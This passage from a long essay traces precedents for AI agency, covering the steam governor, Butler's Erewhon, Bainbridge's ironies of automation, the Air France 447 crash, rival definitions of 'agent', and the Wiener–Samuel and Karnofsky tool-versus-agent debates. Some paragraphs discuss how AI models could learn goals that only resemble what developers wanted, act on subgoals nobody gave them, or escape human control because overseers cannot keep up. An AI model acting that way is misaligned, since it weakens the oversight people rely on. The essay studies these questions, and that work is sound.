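4. With less steam the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens again.

Engineers call this negative feedback, because a change in the engine's speed causes an adjustment that opposes the change. Ashby's thermostat works on the same principle. In the simplest design, the balls settle at a vertical distance *h* below the hinge:

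h = g / ω²

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. At 60 turns a minute the balls hang 24.8 centimetres below the hinge, and at 63 turns they hang 22.5 centimetres below. A 5 per cent increase in speed therefore lifts them by about 2.3 centimetres, enough to move a lever.

The governor does not hold the speed perfectly. If the owner adds looms, the valve has to stay further open, so the balls have to hang lower, which they do only when the engine runs more slowly. The engine therefore settles slightly below its old speed. Some governors also overcorrected, so the engine alternated between running too fast and too slowly. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out the conditions under which such swings die away.

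A person still lights the boiler, decides what the engine is for and chooses its speed by adjusting the linkage between the balls and the valve. The governor then makes thousands of corrections that nobody orders or sees. If direction means steering the work while it goes on, the governor directs the engine's speed instead of the engineer, and the first premise is false of a machine from 1788. But the engineer still sets the speed to be maintained, and the governor responds only to speed. If a worker's sleeve catches in a belt and slows the engine, the governor lets in more steam. Philosophers disagree about whether such a device is a very simple agent.

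### Butler's *Book of the Machines*

Self-regulating engines were common by 1872, when the English writer Samuel Butler published his novel *Erewhon*. The people of Erewhon have destroyed their machines, and the narrator summarises "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded them to do so.

Butler's author grants that machines have little or no consciousness now, but says the same was once true of the ancestors of animals, and machines are developing far faster. One objection is that machines respond to the world only through people. When one train whistles, another stops because its driver hears the whistle. He replies that machines once had no means of signalling at all, so a machine may one day hear the whistle itself. To the objection that machines cannot reproduce without people, he answers that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee. Licklider later used the fig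 tree and its insect to describe a partnership, but Butler's author thinks machines come to rule people by serving them. Many people already spend their lives tending machines, and anybody who refuses to adopt a better machine loses to a competitor who does.

Another Erewhonian writer replies that machines are only limbs outside the body, which people, unlike other animals, can put down and pick up when needed. A spade, for example, lengthens the digger's forearm. Kapp published much the same theory five years later. In the novel, however, the first writer wins the argument, and the Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

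The second writer is right about the spade, but the limb theory explains the governor badly because nothing connects the mill owner to the steam valve as a nerve connects a person to their hand. The first writer shows that people depend on machines, but not that machines rule them. A village also depends on its well without being ruled by it. His argument from competition is better, and it does not require machines to have aims. Each mill owner may freely choose an engine and decide what it does, yet be unable to compete without one. People would then control every machine without controlling where their growing use of machines leads.

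### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Designers of later automatic systems often kept a person in the control room in case something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on studies of chemical plants, power stations and aircraft to explain why this person would find the job so hard. She wrote that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to eliminate them, but still needs them for the leftover tasks that Licklider had noticed in 1960. These tasks are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

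An operator needs practice to take over from an automatic system, but the system keeps him from getting it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions. One who is out of practice makes it swing back and forth around the target, and cannot tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the swings. Something has usually gone wrong by the time he takes over, so he needs more skill than normal, but lack of practice has left him with less. He also needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over in an emergency has no time to do this.

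Watching is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Managers may ask the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. People who overruled an AI system on fake hotel reviews had a similar difficulty.

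Bainbridge suggested giving operators some manual control in every shift, or training them on simulators. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a system that keeps compensating for a developing fault may hide it until it is beyond control. If a failure would happen too fast for a person to respond and no reliable automatic response exists, she thought people should build the plant only if they could accept the consequences of failure. Ironically, she wrote, the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators hardly ever get to practise. Engineers now apply her argument to AI agents. *AI and the ironies of automation*, for example, applies it to office work in which a person is supposed to watch the agents and intervene.

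### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed two years later. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet on autopilot. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At about 2.08 a.m. the co-pilots turned the aircraft roughly 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and reduced speed slightly. The crew chose the course and speed, and the automatic systems maintained them.

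By 2:10:05, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer matched, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the system that controls the engines' thrust. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The co-pilot who was flying, a 32-year-old with 2,936 flying hours, announced that he had the controls and pulled the nose up.

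The speed shown on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. By then the aircraft had climbed steeply and lost about 50 knots. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began sounding continuously, and the pilot kept raising the nose. When the captain returned less than a minute later, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

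Much of this follows Bainbridge's account. The autopilot disconnected because it was receiving bad data, and the pilots had to work with the same data. They had practised recovering from a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected it, and had not been trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude. The captain had missed the events that would have helped him understand what was happening. A stream of messages appeared on the central display, but none identified the airspeed readings as the problem.

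The automatic systems also misled the crew after handing back control. The flight director, which shows the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and then came back by itself. When the stall warning began, the flight director was indicating a slight climb, and BEA thinks the pilot probably followed it. Later, as the plane fell, the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the readings they used to detect a stall, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning.

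The pilots' conduct also mattered. They did not tell each other clearly what they were trying to do, and the less experienced of the two was serving as the captain's relief. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings without straying far from their flight path, so the hand-over did not make a crash inevitable. But BEA also found that other crews had tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, and it thought this part of the crew's behaviour could happen again. One accident cannot show whether autopilots make flying more dangerous overall, because it leaves out the errors they prevent.

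French courts have disagreed about who was responsible for the 2009 crash. A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in April 2023, according to *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (Bir, 2026). *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (AFP, 2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and called them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes that the pilots acted within. Each company received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros, and both said they would appeal, according to *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (RTTNews, 2026).

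The pilots could do very little by the end, and the appeal court considered whether those who had designed the aircraft and trained its crew were responsible. A person may formally take back control of a machine and still be unable to direct it.

### Which claims of novelty have precedents

These instruments divided the work differently across Licklider's four functions. In the table, the slave manages a shop and the autopilot is in normal flight.

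| Instrument | Initiative | Direction | Integration | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave | Master opens the shop; slave starts each deal | Slave | Slave | Master, but the slave has aims of his own |
| Sheepdog | Shepherd | Shepherd by whistle; dog from moment to moment | Mostly dog | Shepherd |
| Governor | Engineer starts the engine | Governor, for speed only | Governor, with one measurement and one valve | Engineer |
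| Autopilot | Crew | Crew choose course, height and speed; autopilot keeps to them | Autopilot | Crew, within the designers' limits |

The first premise is false if it means that people guided every earlier instrument while it worked. It is more plausible if it means that a person set the criterion, as was true in all four cases, though masters could never be sure that their slaves accepted that criterion.

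Several things that people present as new in AI are therefore old. The governor, and machines before it, acted without step-by-step guidance. Slaves made deals that their owners had not ordered, and lawyers worked out who should pay. Operators struggled to supervise systems that outperformed them long before language models were in use.

None of the four, however, is a manufactured thing that can take a goal in ordinary words and work out how to reach it across many kinds of tasks. The slave could do this but was a person, and the governor and the autopilot could each do only the job their designers had specified. In the past, then, only living beings had wide judgement, and they also had wants of their own, which owners tried to control through law, breeding or force. An AI agent is manufactured and has some of the steward's range, but we cannot tell from the history of instruments whether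 it also has anything like the steward's own aims.

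## What makes something an agent

Most writers accept that an agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and changes them when circumstances change. They disagree about what else an agent needs, such as aims of its own, partly because they use the word for different purposes. A Roman steward had his own aims and was clearly an agent, but an AI agent may have none, so whether it counts depends on the definition.

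Computer scientists have used the word "agent" most freely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven of the field's definitions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes thermostats. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser wrote in 1997 that an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Michael Wooldridge wrote in 1999 that agents act to "meet their design objectives". Much of the present dispute is about the difference between pursuing one's own agenda and meeting design objectives.

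*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) attributes some of the confusion about the term to language models, since developers now call many kinds of product AI agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that recent agents are distinctive because they work over long periods, act autonomously, pursue goals, and operate in open environments that nobody has fully modelled for them. Each of these properties existed in earlier systems, but no single general-purpose system had all four.

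### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a thing is an agent if treating it as one is the best way to predict what it will do. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict behavior. We can use physics, as we do for a falling stone. We can rely on a thing's design, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. Or we can assume that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. A chess player facing a computer cannot work through its circuits or its program, but she can predict that it will take her undefended queen, because that is the best move.

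Dennett's reason was that the third method reveals patterns the others miss. He imagined Martians who could predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They would foresee the exact finger movements he uses to place an order, but they would not see that he could have placed the same order by telephone, and would have if his computer had failed. Someone who knows he wants the shares can see this immediately.

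We can describe almost anything in terms of goals. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but we learn nothing new from this, so on Dennett's view the lectern is not an agent. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it wants the room at 20 degrees" is only slightly more useful than an explanation of how it works.

One difficulty is that whether something counts as an agent seems to depend on who is predicting it. An engineer with enough time could predict the chess computer from its program. Dennett would reply that the pattern in its behavior is there whether or not she uses it. The method can also give bad predictions. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that language-model agents have faults that normal agents lack, and that people get less use out of them by ignoring this. If that is right, these systems pass Dennett's test less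 clearly than their fluent writing suggests.

### The causal definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. By contrast, a rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

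Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise on the left. The chances of getting the cheese are therefore:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

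If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned this will go left. It should also head left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from the one it chooses. A clockwork mouse that always went right would have behaved the same as the real one until the experimenter made one of these changes.

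Kenton and colleagues wanted this kind of test for safety reasons. A system that competently pursues a goal may do harm in conditions its designers did not foresee, and researchers often just assume which parts of the system pursue the goal. With a causal definition, they can in principle find out by experiment.

Under this definition, a thermostat by itself is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that for many systems that learn by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the finished program usually is not, because it no longer adapts.

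This definition predates ChatGPT by a few months. On its most natural reading, a language model can be an agent for the length of a task, even though its internal settings are usually fixed after training, because it can respond to news about the effects of its actions. If a programmer tells a coding agent that the usual command for saving a file now deletes it, a competent one will use another command, although it may have forgotten the lesson by the next task.

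### Agency by degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are interested in regulation, and a single line between agents and everything else would be of little use to a regulator who has to supervise both a game-playing program and a driverless car. They rate systems from 0 to 5 on four scales. *Autonomy* is how far the system can act without outside direction. *Efficacy* is how much it can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is. *Goal complexity* is highest for a system that can generate goals without limit and interpret vague ones. *Generality* is the range of tasks it can do. These were their ratings for four systems, two of which are language models that their developers have since replaced:

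| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car is more autonomous than Claude but does fewer kinds of things, so it is a mistake to ask which is more of an agent. A system's ratings can also change while its model stays the same, for example when a developer connects it to a web browser. The ratings are judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the scales need more work. They still require any agent to have a goal and some influence on its environment.

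In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton describe agency using seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from mistakes, and doing all of this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of them. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks it for dust has several, as does a sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for a place to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call such things agents, as long as we remember how limited they are. They argue that agency and intelligence must have evolved together, because animals learn by acting and finding out that they were wrong. If so, agency probably had no sudden beginning, and a definition that fits only adult humans would leave out most of its history.

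### Floridi's agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi separates being an agent from being intelligent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), he and Jeff Sanders set three conditions. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment affect each other. It must be autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without an outside prompt. It must also be adaptable, meaning that experience can change the rules it follows. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that this list leaves out goals, although people usually build artificial systems to achieve something.

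Whether something meets the conditions for agency depends on what the observer takes into account, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. Their example is a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes of coloured beads, which learned to play noughts and crosses. After each game, its operator added or removed beads to make winning moves more likely. Someone who watched only the moves over a whole tournament would see an opponent that learned, while someone who knew about the beads would see a fixed procedure for adding and removing them.

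Floridi and Sanders wanted to be able to say that a computer system had done good or harm without first settling whether it had a mind. Floridi later applied the idea to ChatGPT, arguing that AI succeeds at tasks without the intelligence that people would need for them. A dishwasher similarly cleans plates without understanding dirt. This usefully corrects the assumption that anything that writes a good letter must understand it. But whether a system counts as an agent then depends heavily on the level of abstraction, meaning how much detail we include when we describe it. A critic could object that almost any complicated machine becomes an agent if we leave out enough detail.

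### Forethought, reflection and goals of one's own

Many philosophers and psychologists start from human action, and so expect much more of an agent. On the standard theory in philosophy, an action is something that a person's beliefs and desires cause in the right way, as when someone reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and thinks there is some in it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and argue that the models satisfy key conditions in several theories of mental representation. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that starting from human action makes simpler kinds of agency hard to explain.

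The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that human agency consists of intention, forethought, self-regulation and reflection on one's own conduct. He was arguing against the view that the environment controls behaviour. A student will study tonight because she imagines qualifying as a doctor one day, and she can notice that her method isn't working and change it.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons are distinguished by having desires about their desires. An addict, for example, may want the drug and also want not to want it. Frankfurt called a creature that does not care which of its desires it acts on a "wanton", and he included animals and very young children. Since wantons still act, his account is about what makes something a person rather than an agent, though it is sometimes used to argue that AI cannot be an agent.

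Another group of theories begins with living things. A bacterium that swims towards sugar will die if it stops finding any, so success and failure matter to the bacterium itself, not only to an observer. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this view and observes that engineers set the standards of success for AI systems from outside, for instance by choosing what to reward in training. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes a similar point about thermostats and reserves agency for systems that produce their own anticipation of the future and act on it.

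Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply three conditions for agency to language models. An agent must produce itself through its own activity, as a cell does when it rebuilds its membrane. It must generate its own norms or goals. It must also be the source of its interactions with the environment, not just a participant in them. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third.

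These theories are appealing because they explain what it is for something to go well or badly for an agent, but they explain little about competence. For example, a chess program will beat any human player even though it has nothing at stake in the game.

### Agentic and agentive systems

In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) call a system *agentic* if its competence comes from a workflow that engineers have built around it, and *agentive* if the corresponding abilities arise inside the system. They compare systems by their goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They aim to show where automation ends and agency begins, because companies advertise coding assistants as agents while other people fear machines that escape human control.

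An agentic system, such as a coding agent, may learn by keeping a file of notes that its software inserts into each new session. In a passage quoted on the blog of the education writer Downes (2026), the paper describes a system that instead changes its own internal settings as a result of real and simulated experience. Xing and colleagues think genuine agency requires this kind of learning. They also propose a design for such a system, which they expect to remain under human oversight.

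Whether an AI system's notes are part of it depends on what "the system" means. The notes are external to the language model, but they are as much a part of the product somebody buys as the model is. Engelbart similarly treated a trained person and her filing cabinet as one system, and keeping files did not stop her from being an agent.

Still, where control is located makes a practical difference. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes today's AI agents as text predictors that engineers have connected to separate control software. The connection between the two can be a bottleneck, but it also gives people a place to inspect or block what the model does. An agentive system might have fewer such places.

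### The argument from delegated goals

The demanding accounts supply the material for a popular argument that AI agents are not really agents, because they only pursue delegated goals, which somebody else gave them. Written out, it has three premises:

1. An agent must have goals that originate in itself.
2. A goal that somebody else gave to a system does not originate in that system.
3. Every goal that an AI agent has is one that people gave it.

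Conclusion: AI agents are not agents.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Employees and soldiers are the obvious test of the premises. A soldier ordered by his officer to hold a bridge did not choose that goal, and he may think the bridge worthless. Yet he chooses his position, saves his ammunition and moves when the enemy appears behind him. If he shoots a prisoner because he was told to, we blame him as well as the officer.

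The first premise only requires an agent to have some goals of its own, so the soldier, who wants to survive and go home, is not strictly a counterexample. This is the best reply a defender of the argument can give. Without any delegated goals, the soldier would still want to eat, while a coding agent without a task does nothing. Likewise, an accountant accepts a client's goal because of goals she already has, such as paying her rent.

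But the soldier's wish to go home does not seem to be what makes him an agent when he defends the bridge. If he were so devoted that he wanted only to carry out his orders, he would still be an agent. Someone defending the argument could answer that this devotion is the soldier's own, because he came to believe in the cause. That may be true, but then a goal can come from somebody else and become one's own, so the second premise has to be given up.

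"Originate" also cannot mean that a goal has no outside cause. People get hunger from evolution and much of their ambition from their parents. Breeders gave the sheepdog its urge to herd, and the urge is still the dog's own. If a goal's history does not determine whose it is, something about the system's present state must. Frankfurt would ask whether the system can question the goal, and theorists of living systems would ask whether it has anything at stake in it. The argument is then only as strong as the demanding definition it relies on.

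The third premise is a factual claim, and intermediate goals cast doubt on it. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make an online shop's checkout page faster. The agent finds a slow database search, decides that it needs a copy of the database to experiment on, and starts making one. Nobody gave it the goal of copying the database. The defender can fairly say that this goal comes from the task and ends when the page is fast enough. Chai and Railton agree that people still specify most of the final goals of AI systems, and that these systems are free mainly to form plans and subgoals. They still call such systems agents, and treat the ability to revise one's final goals as a further development.

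Borrowed goals do not explain everything an AI agent does. The traveller's two conditions left her agent to make 15 of the 20 bits of selection in her booking, and it made them through tendencies that she had not given it as goals. Its developers may not have given it these as goals either. Developers reward behaviour that they can measure, and a model could learn to pursue something that only resembles what they wanted. People would have caused such a goal without giving it to the model. Whether AI agents have such goals has to be judged from their conduct.

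Even if all three premises were true, they would establish only where the agent's goal came from. Before she goes to bed, the programmer most needs to know how the agent will pursue that goal, because that determines the state of her database in the morning.

### Seven test cases

The table applies the definitions to the same things so that they are easier to compare. The thermostat is a simple wall-mounted one. The chess engine searches through possible moves, and the route planner shows a driver the fastest way through live traffic. The chatbot can only write replies, while the coding agent works on a programmer's task overnight, running and correcting its own code. Kenton and colleagues themselves discuss thermostats and firms, and Barandiaran and Almendros discuss language models, but most of the other verdicts come from applying a definition to a case its author may not have considered.

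| Case | Dennett | Kenton and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Floridi and Sanders | Bandura | Barandiaran and Almendros | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Barely | Only with its designers | Very low | No | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | If given new rules | Low | If it learns | No | No | No |
| Route planner | Yes | Yes | Low | If it learns | No | No | No |
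| Company | Yes | Yes | High | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Arguably |
| Chatbot | Yes | Within a conversation | Middling | Arguably | Disputed | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Within a task | Fairly high | Yes | Disputed | No | No |

People disagree about the thermostat because they draw its boundary in different places. It works because its designers understood how heating affects a room. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) says that a thermostat has no model of outcomes except the one implicit in its design.

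The route planner changes its advice when a bridge closes, because taking the bridge would now have a different effect. This is enough to make it an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. Floridi and Sanders also require an agent's rules to change with experience, so a planner that uses the same method for ten years does not qualify, even if it is good at avoiding traffic jams. The chess engine raises the same issue, except that somebody has to tell it if the rules of chess change, as they would have to tell a human player.

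Companies fit nearly every definition of an agent well, though they have no brains or bodies. They plan, learn, and sometimes reconsider their purpose, because the people inside them do these things. So anyone who says that an AI system can't be an agent because it consists of parts following procedures has to explain why a company can be one. A reasonable answer is that a company's parts are themselves agents. It is harder to say whether a company has goals of its own. It has to earn money to survive, much as a bacterium has to feed, but its founders chose its purpose and its owners can close it down.

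The same language model could be inside both the chatbot and the coding agent, but the coding agent rates higher because its software lets it act, see the result and act again without waiting for a person. Definitions based on what it does overnight mostly count it as an agent, while those based on where its goals and abilities come from do not. People who use different definitions could therefore agree on everything it did and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

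### Agents that are also tools

Something can be both a tool and an agent, because "tool" describes how a person uses it and "agent" describes how it works. Harari treats the two as mutually exclusive when he calls AI an agent and not a tool. Dennett would count a chess engine as an agent, yet a grandmaster uses one as a tool to prepare for a match. Aristotle called the look-out man an instrument of the ship's pilot, and the look-out man is an agent by any definition in the table. Likewise, people who complain that an employer treats them as tools are objecting to being used, not doubting that they can act.

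So the argument from past tools can't be settled merely by showing that AI systems are agents in some sense or that people use them as tools. Its premise about direction depends on who performs Licklider's four functions. For that premise, it matters more whether a system carries out the actions it selects, which is the basis of Holden Karnofsky's distinction between tool AI and agent AI.

Some uses of AI fit neither "tool" nor "agent" well. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that a person and a language model can together produce "midtended" forms of agency, which come closer to forming an intention than earlier technologies did. A novelist might write half a sentence and accept the model's ending because it is better than the one she had in mind, or because she has forgotten hers. She did not fully intend the finished sentence before she read it, and it was written partly by a model that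 does not intend things the way she does.

### Consciousness and moral responsibility

None of the definitions in the table requires an agent to be conscious, though some people would add that requirement. A company can set prices without anyone supposing that the company itself feels anything. Conversely, patients occasionally wake during surgery while paralysed by a drug, and they may feel pain without being able to move.

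Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, or having experiences such as pain, from access consciousness, which Chai and Railton describe as representing one's own mental states and using them to guide thought and action. Chai and Railton currently see little reason to think that AI agents have experiences, though they admit that nobody understands experience well. A system that models its own workings might have the beginnings of access consciousness. Noema's *Why AI Doesn’t Need A ‘Mind’ To Matter* (2026) recalls the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a spectator at a cricket match who watches the players and then looks for the team spirit as if it were another thing on the field. Ryle thought that people make the same mistake when they look for a mind behind behaviour. His argument is controversial as a theory of minds, but people who reject it can still study what AI agents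 do without knowing whether they feel anything.

Moral responsibility requires more than agency. A two-year-old can choose to throw a cup, and a dog can choose to steal a sausage, but we do not blame them as we would an adult, because they cannot understand the reasons against doing so or act on them. Floridi and Sanders allowed that an artificial agent could be the source of a wrong without deserving blame for it. An AI system can write a good essay on why stealing is wrong, but people disagree about whether this shows the kind of understanding that blame requires. Calling the system an agent does not settle that question or excuse the person who set it to work.

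## The dispute over whether advanced AI can remain a tool

A grandmaster can use a chess engine as a tool because he decides whether to play the move it recommends. Since 1960, people have argued about whether they could limit much more capable machines to giving advice, and whether they would want to.

### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody put it in, and that machines must therefore always remain under human control. Many had used this belief to dismiss Samuel Butler's warnings. Wiener answered that the machines of Butler's day involved only power, while newer ones also did some thinking and communicating, so assumptions about the old machines did not apply to them. In effect, he rejected the third premise of the argument from past tools.

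One of his examples was a checkers (draughts) program that learned, written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. It reviewed past games and changed how much weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat Samuel.

Wiener thought a machine could escape human control by being faster than people, even if it was not more intelligent. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time, but he did not know he needed to. Wiener compared this to a nervous disease in which the patient cannot stand because his muscles, though they work, send back no information about their position.

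He also argued that slave-owners had wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, and that these aims conflicted. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. He gave no further proof, and a chess engine is a counterexample, since it is far better than its owner at chess and never dominates him. The argument is more plausible for a machine that is competent in many areas, because its owner would have reason to defer to it about nearly everything.

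Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes him as saying that "a machine is not a genie", that it has no will, and that nothing comes out which has not gone in. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that Samuel said the checkers program beat him only through its memory, accuracy and speed. Machines might one day design other machines, but only after people had shown them how, which would require a still deeper understanding. People would therefore remain dominant. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently, and thought it about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

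Samuel's denial that machines have a will does not answer Wiener's main point, because the bottle factory has no will either. Samuel's claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true if it means that the program and its data determine the result. But he had given his program a way to learn, and he could not have foreseen the moves it used to beat him.

His prediction about understanding has held up less well. Developers now train language models that write programs, but nobody can fully explain how the models do it. The training resembles that of the Perceptron, an early learning machine that Burck describes while discussing Samuel's exception. Nobody has copied a brain, but machines can learn a skill that their developers do not understand.

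Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he described the later warnings as an "almost paranoid obsession" and accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings (Samuel, 1981). The failing in the bottle factory was human, since the owner chose the wrong goal. Wiener could have accepted that point, because he was asking people to make sure that the purpose they put into a fast machine was the one they really wanted.

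### Direct manipulation and software agents

By the 1990s, the same disagreement had reached ordinary office software. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences, and Shneiderman and Maes (1997) published excerpts. Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, in which users point at objects on a screen, see the effect immediately and can reverse it, as when they drag a file into a folder. According to a press release from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 1997), his side argued that these techniques had solved difficult problems for two decades, and that most people wanted control and a sense of accomplishment, which an agent working by itself would not give them.

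Maes built software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf. She argued that people had more information and tasks than they could handle by hand, and she wanted agents to work alongside direct manipulation.

An email program she had described in 1994 shows how the two could share control. It tracked what the user did with each message, predicted what the user would do with the next one, and calculated its confidence in the prediction. The user set two confidence thresholds. The program suggested an action above the lower threshold and carried it out above the higher one. With thresholds of 60 and 95 per cent, it would offer to file a newsletter if it was 80 per cent confident, and would file it without asking at 97 per cent. A cautious user could set the upper threshold so high that the program only made suggestions.

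Shneiderman's claim about what people want is more convincing for choices they care about than for computer work in general. Someone choosing a film may enjoy looking through the options, but few people want to inspect every piece of junk mail.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that even a machine more intelligent than people could be an adviser. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small research group that hoped to ensure that such a machine's goals would be good for humanity, and he asked why the machine needed goals at all.

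Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) records a discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. In an email, Karnofsky sketched a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. He pictured it working like Google Maps, where a driver enters a destination, looks at the suggested route and perhaps asks to avoid a certain road. The program revises the route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

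His fuller 2012 version appears in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He wrote that Google Maps scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick the driver, because it is not trying to bring about any result in the world. He then compared the instructions that a tool and an agent would follow. In these instructions, *P* is what the user wants to maximize, and *D* is the data the system already has.

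| | Tool AI | Agent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Use *D* to work out which action would make *P* highest | Use *D* to work out which action would make *P* highest |
| Step 2 | Explain the result to the user, including the action, its likely effects along the way and other actions that score well | Carry out the action |

A programmer who can separate the two steps can choose what the second one does. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its best candidate answers with their scores instead. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software could work this way, and concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of very capable AI. He thought such a tool would be almost as useful as an agent and much safer.

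The tool does as much of the selecting as the agent because the first step is the same. With a tool, though, the user can compare the options and refuse them all.

Karnofsky replied to three objections. The first was that a tool might have to act to gather information. He said that it would treat its data set, *D*, as fixed and could tell people what further data would help. He added that people could let it collect some kinds of data by itself once its proposals had proved sound. The second objection was that an AI able to rewrite its own code would become an agent. He thought people could run the rewriting for a set number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. The third was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power quickly. He did not rule this out, but he thought the remedy was security measures against launching unsafe agents, rather than a theory of friendly goals.

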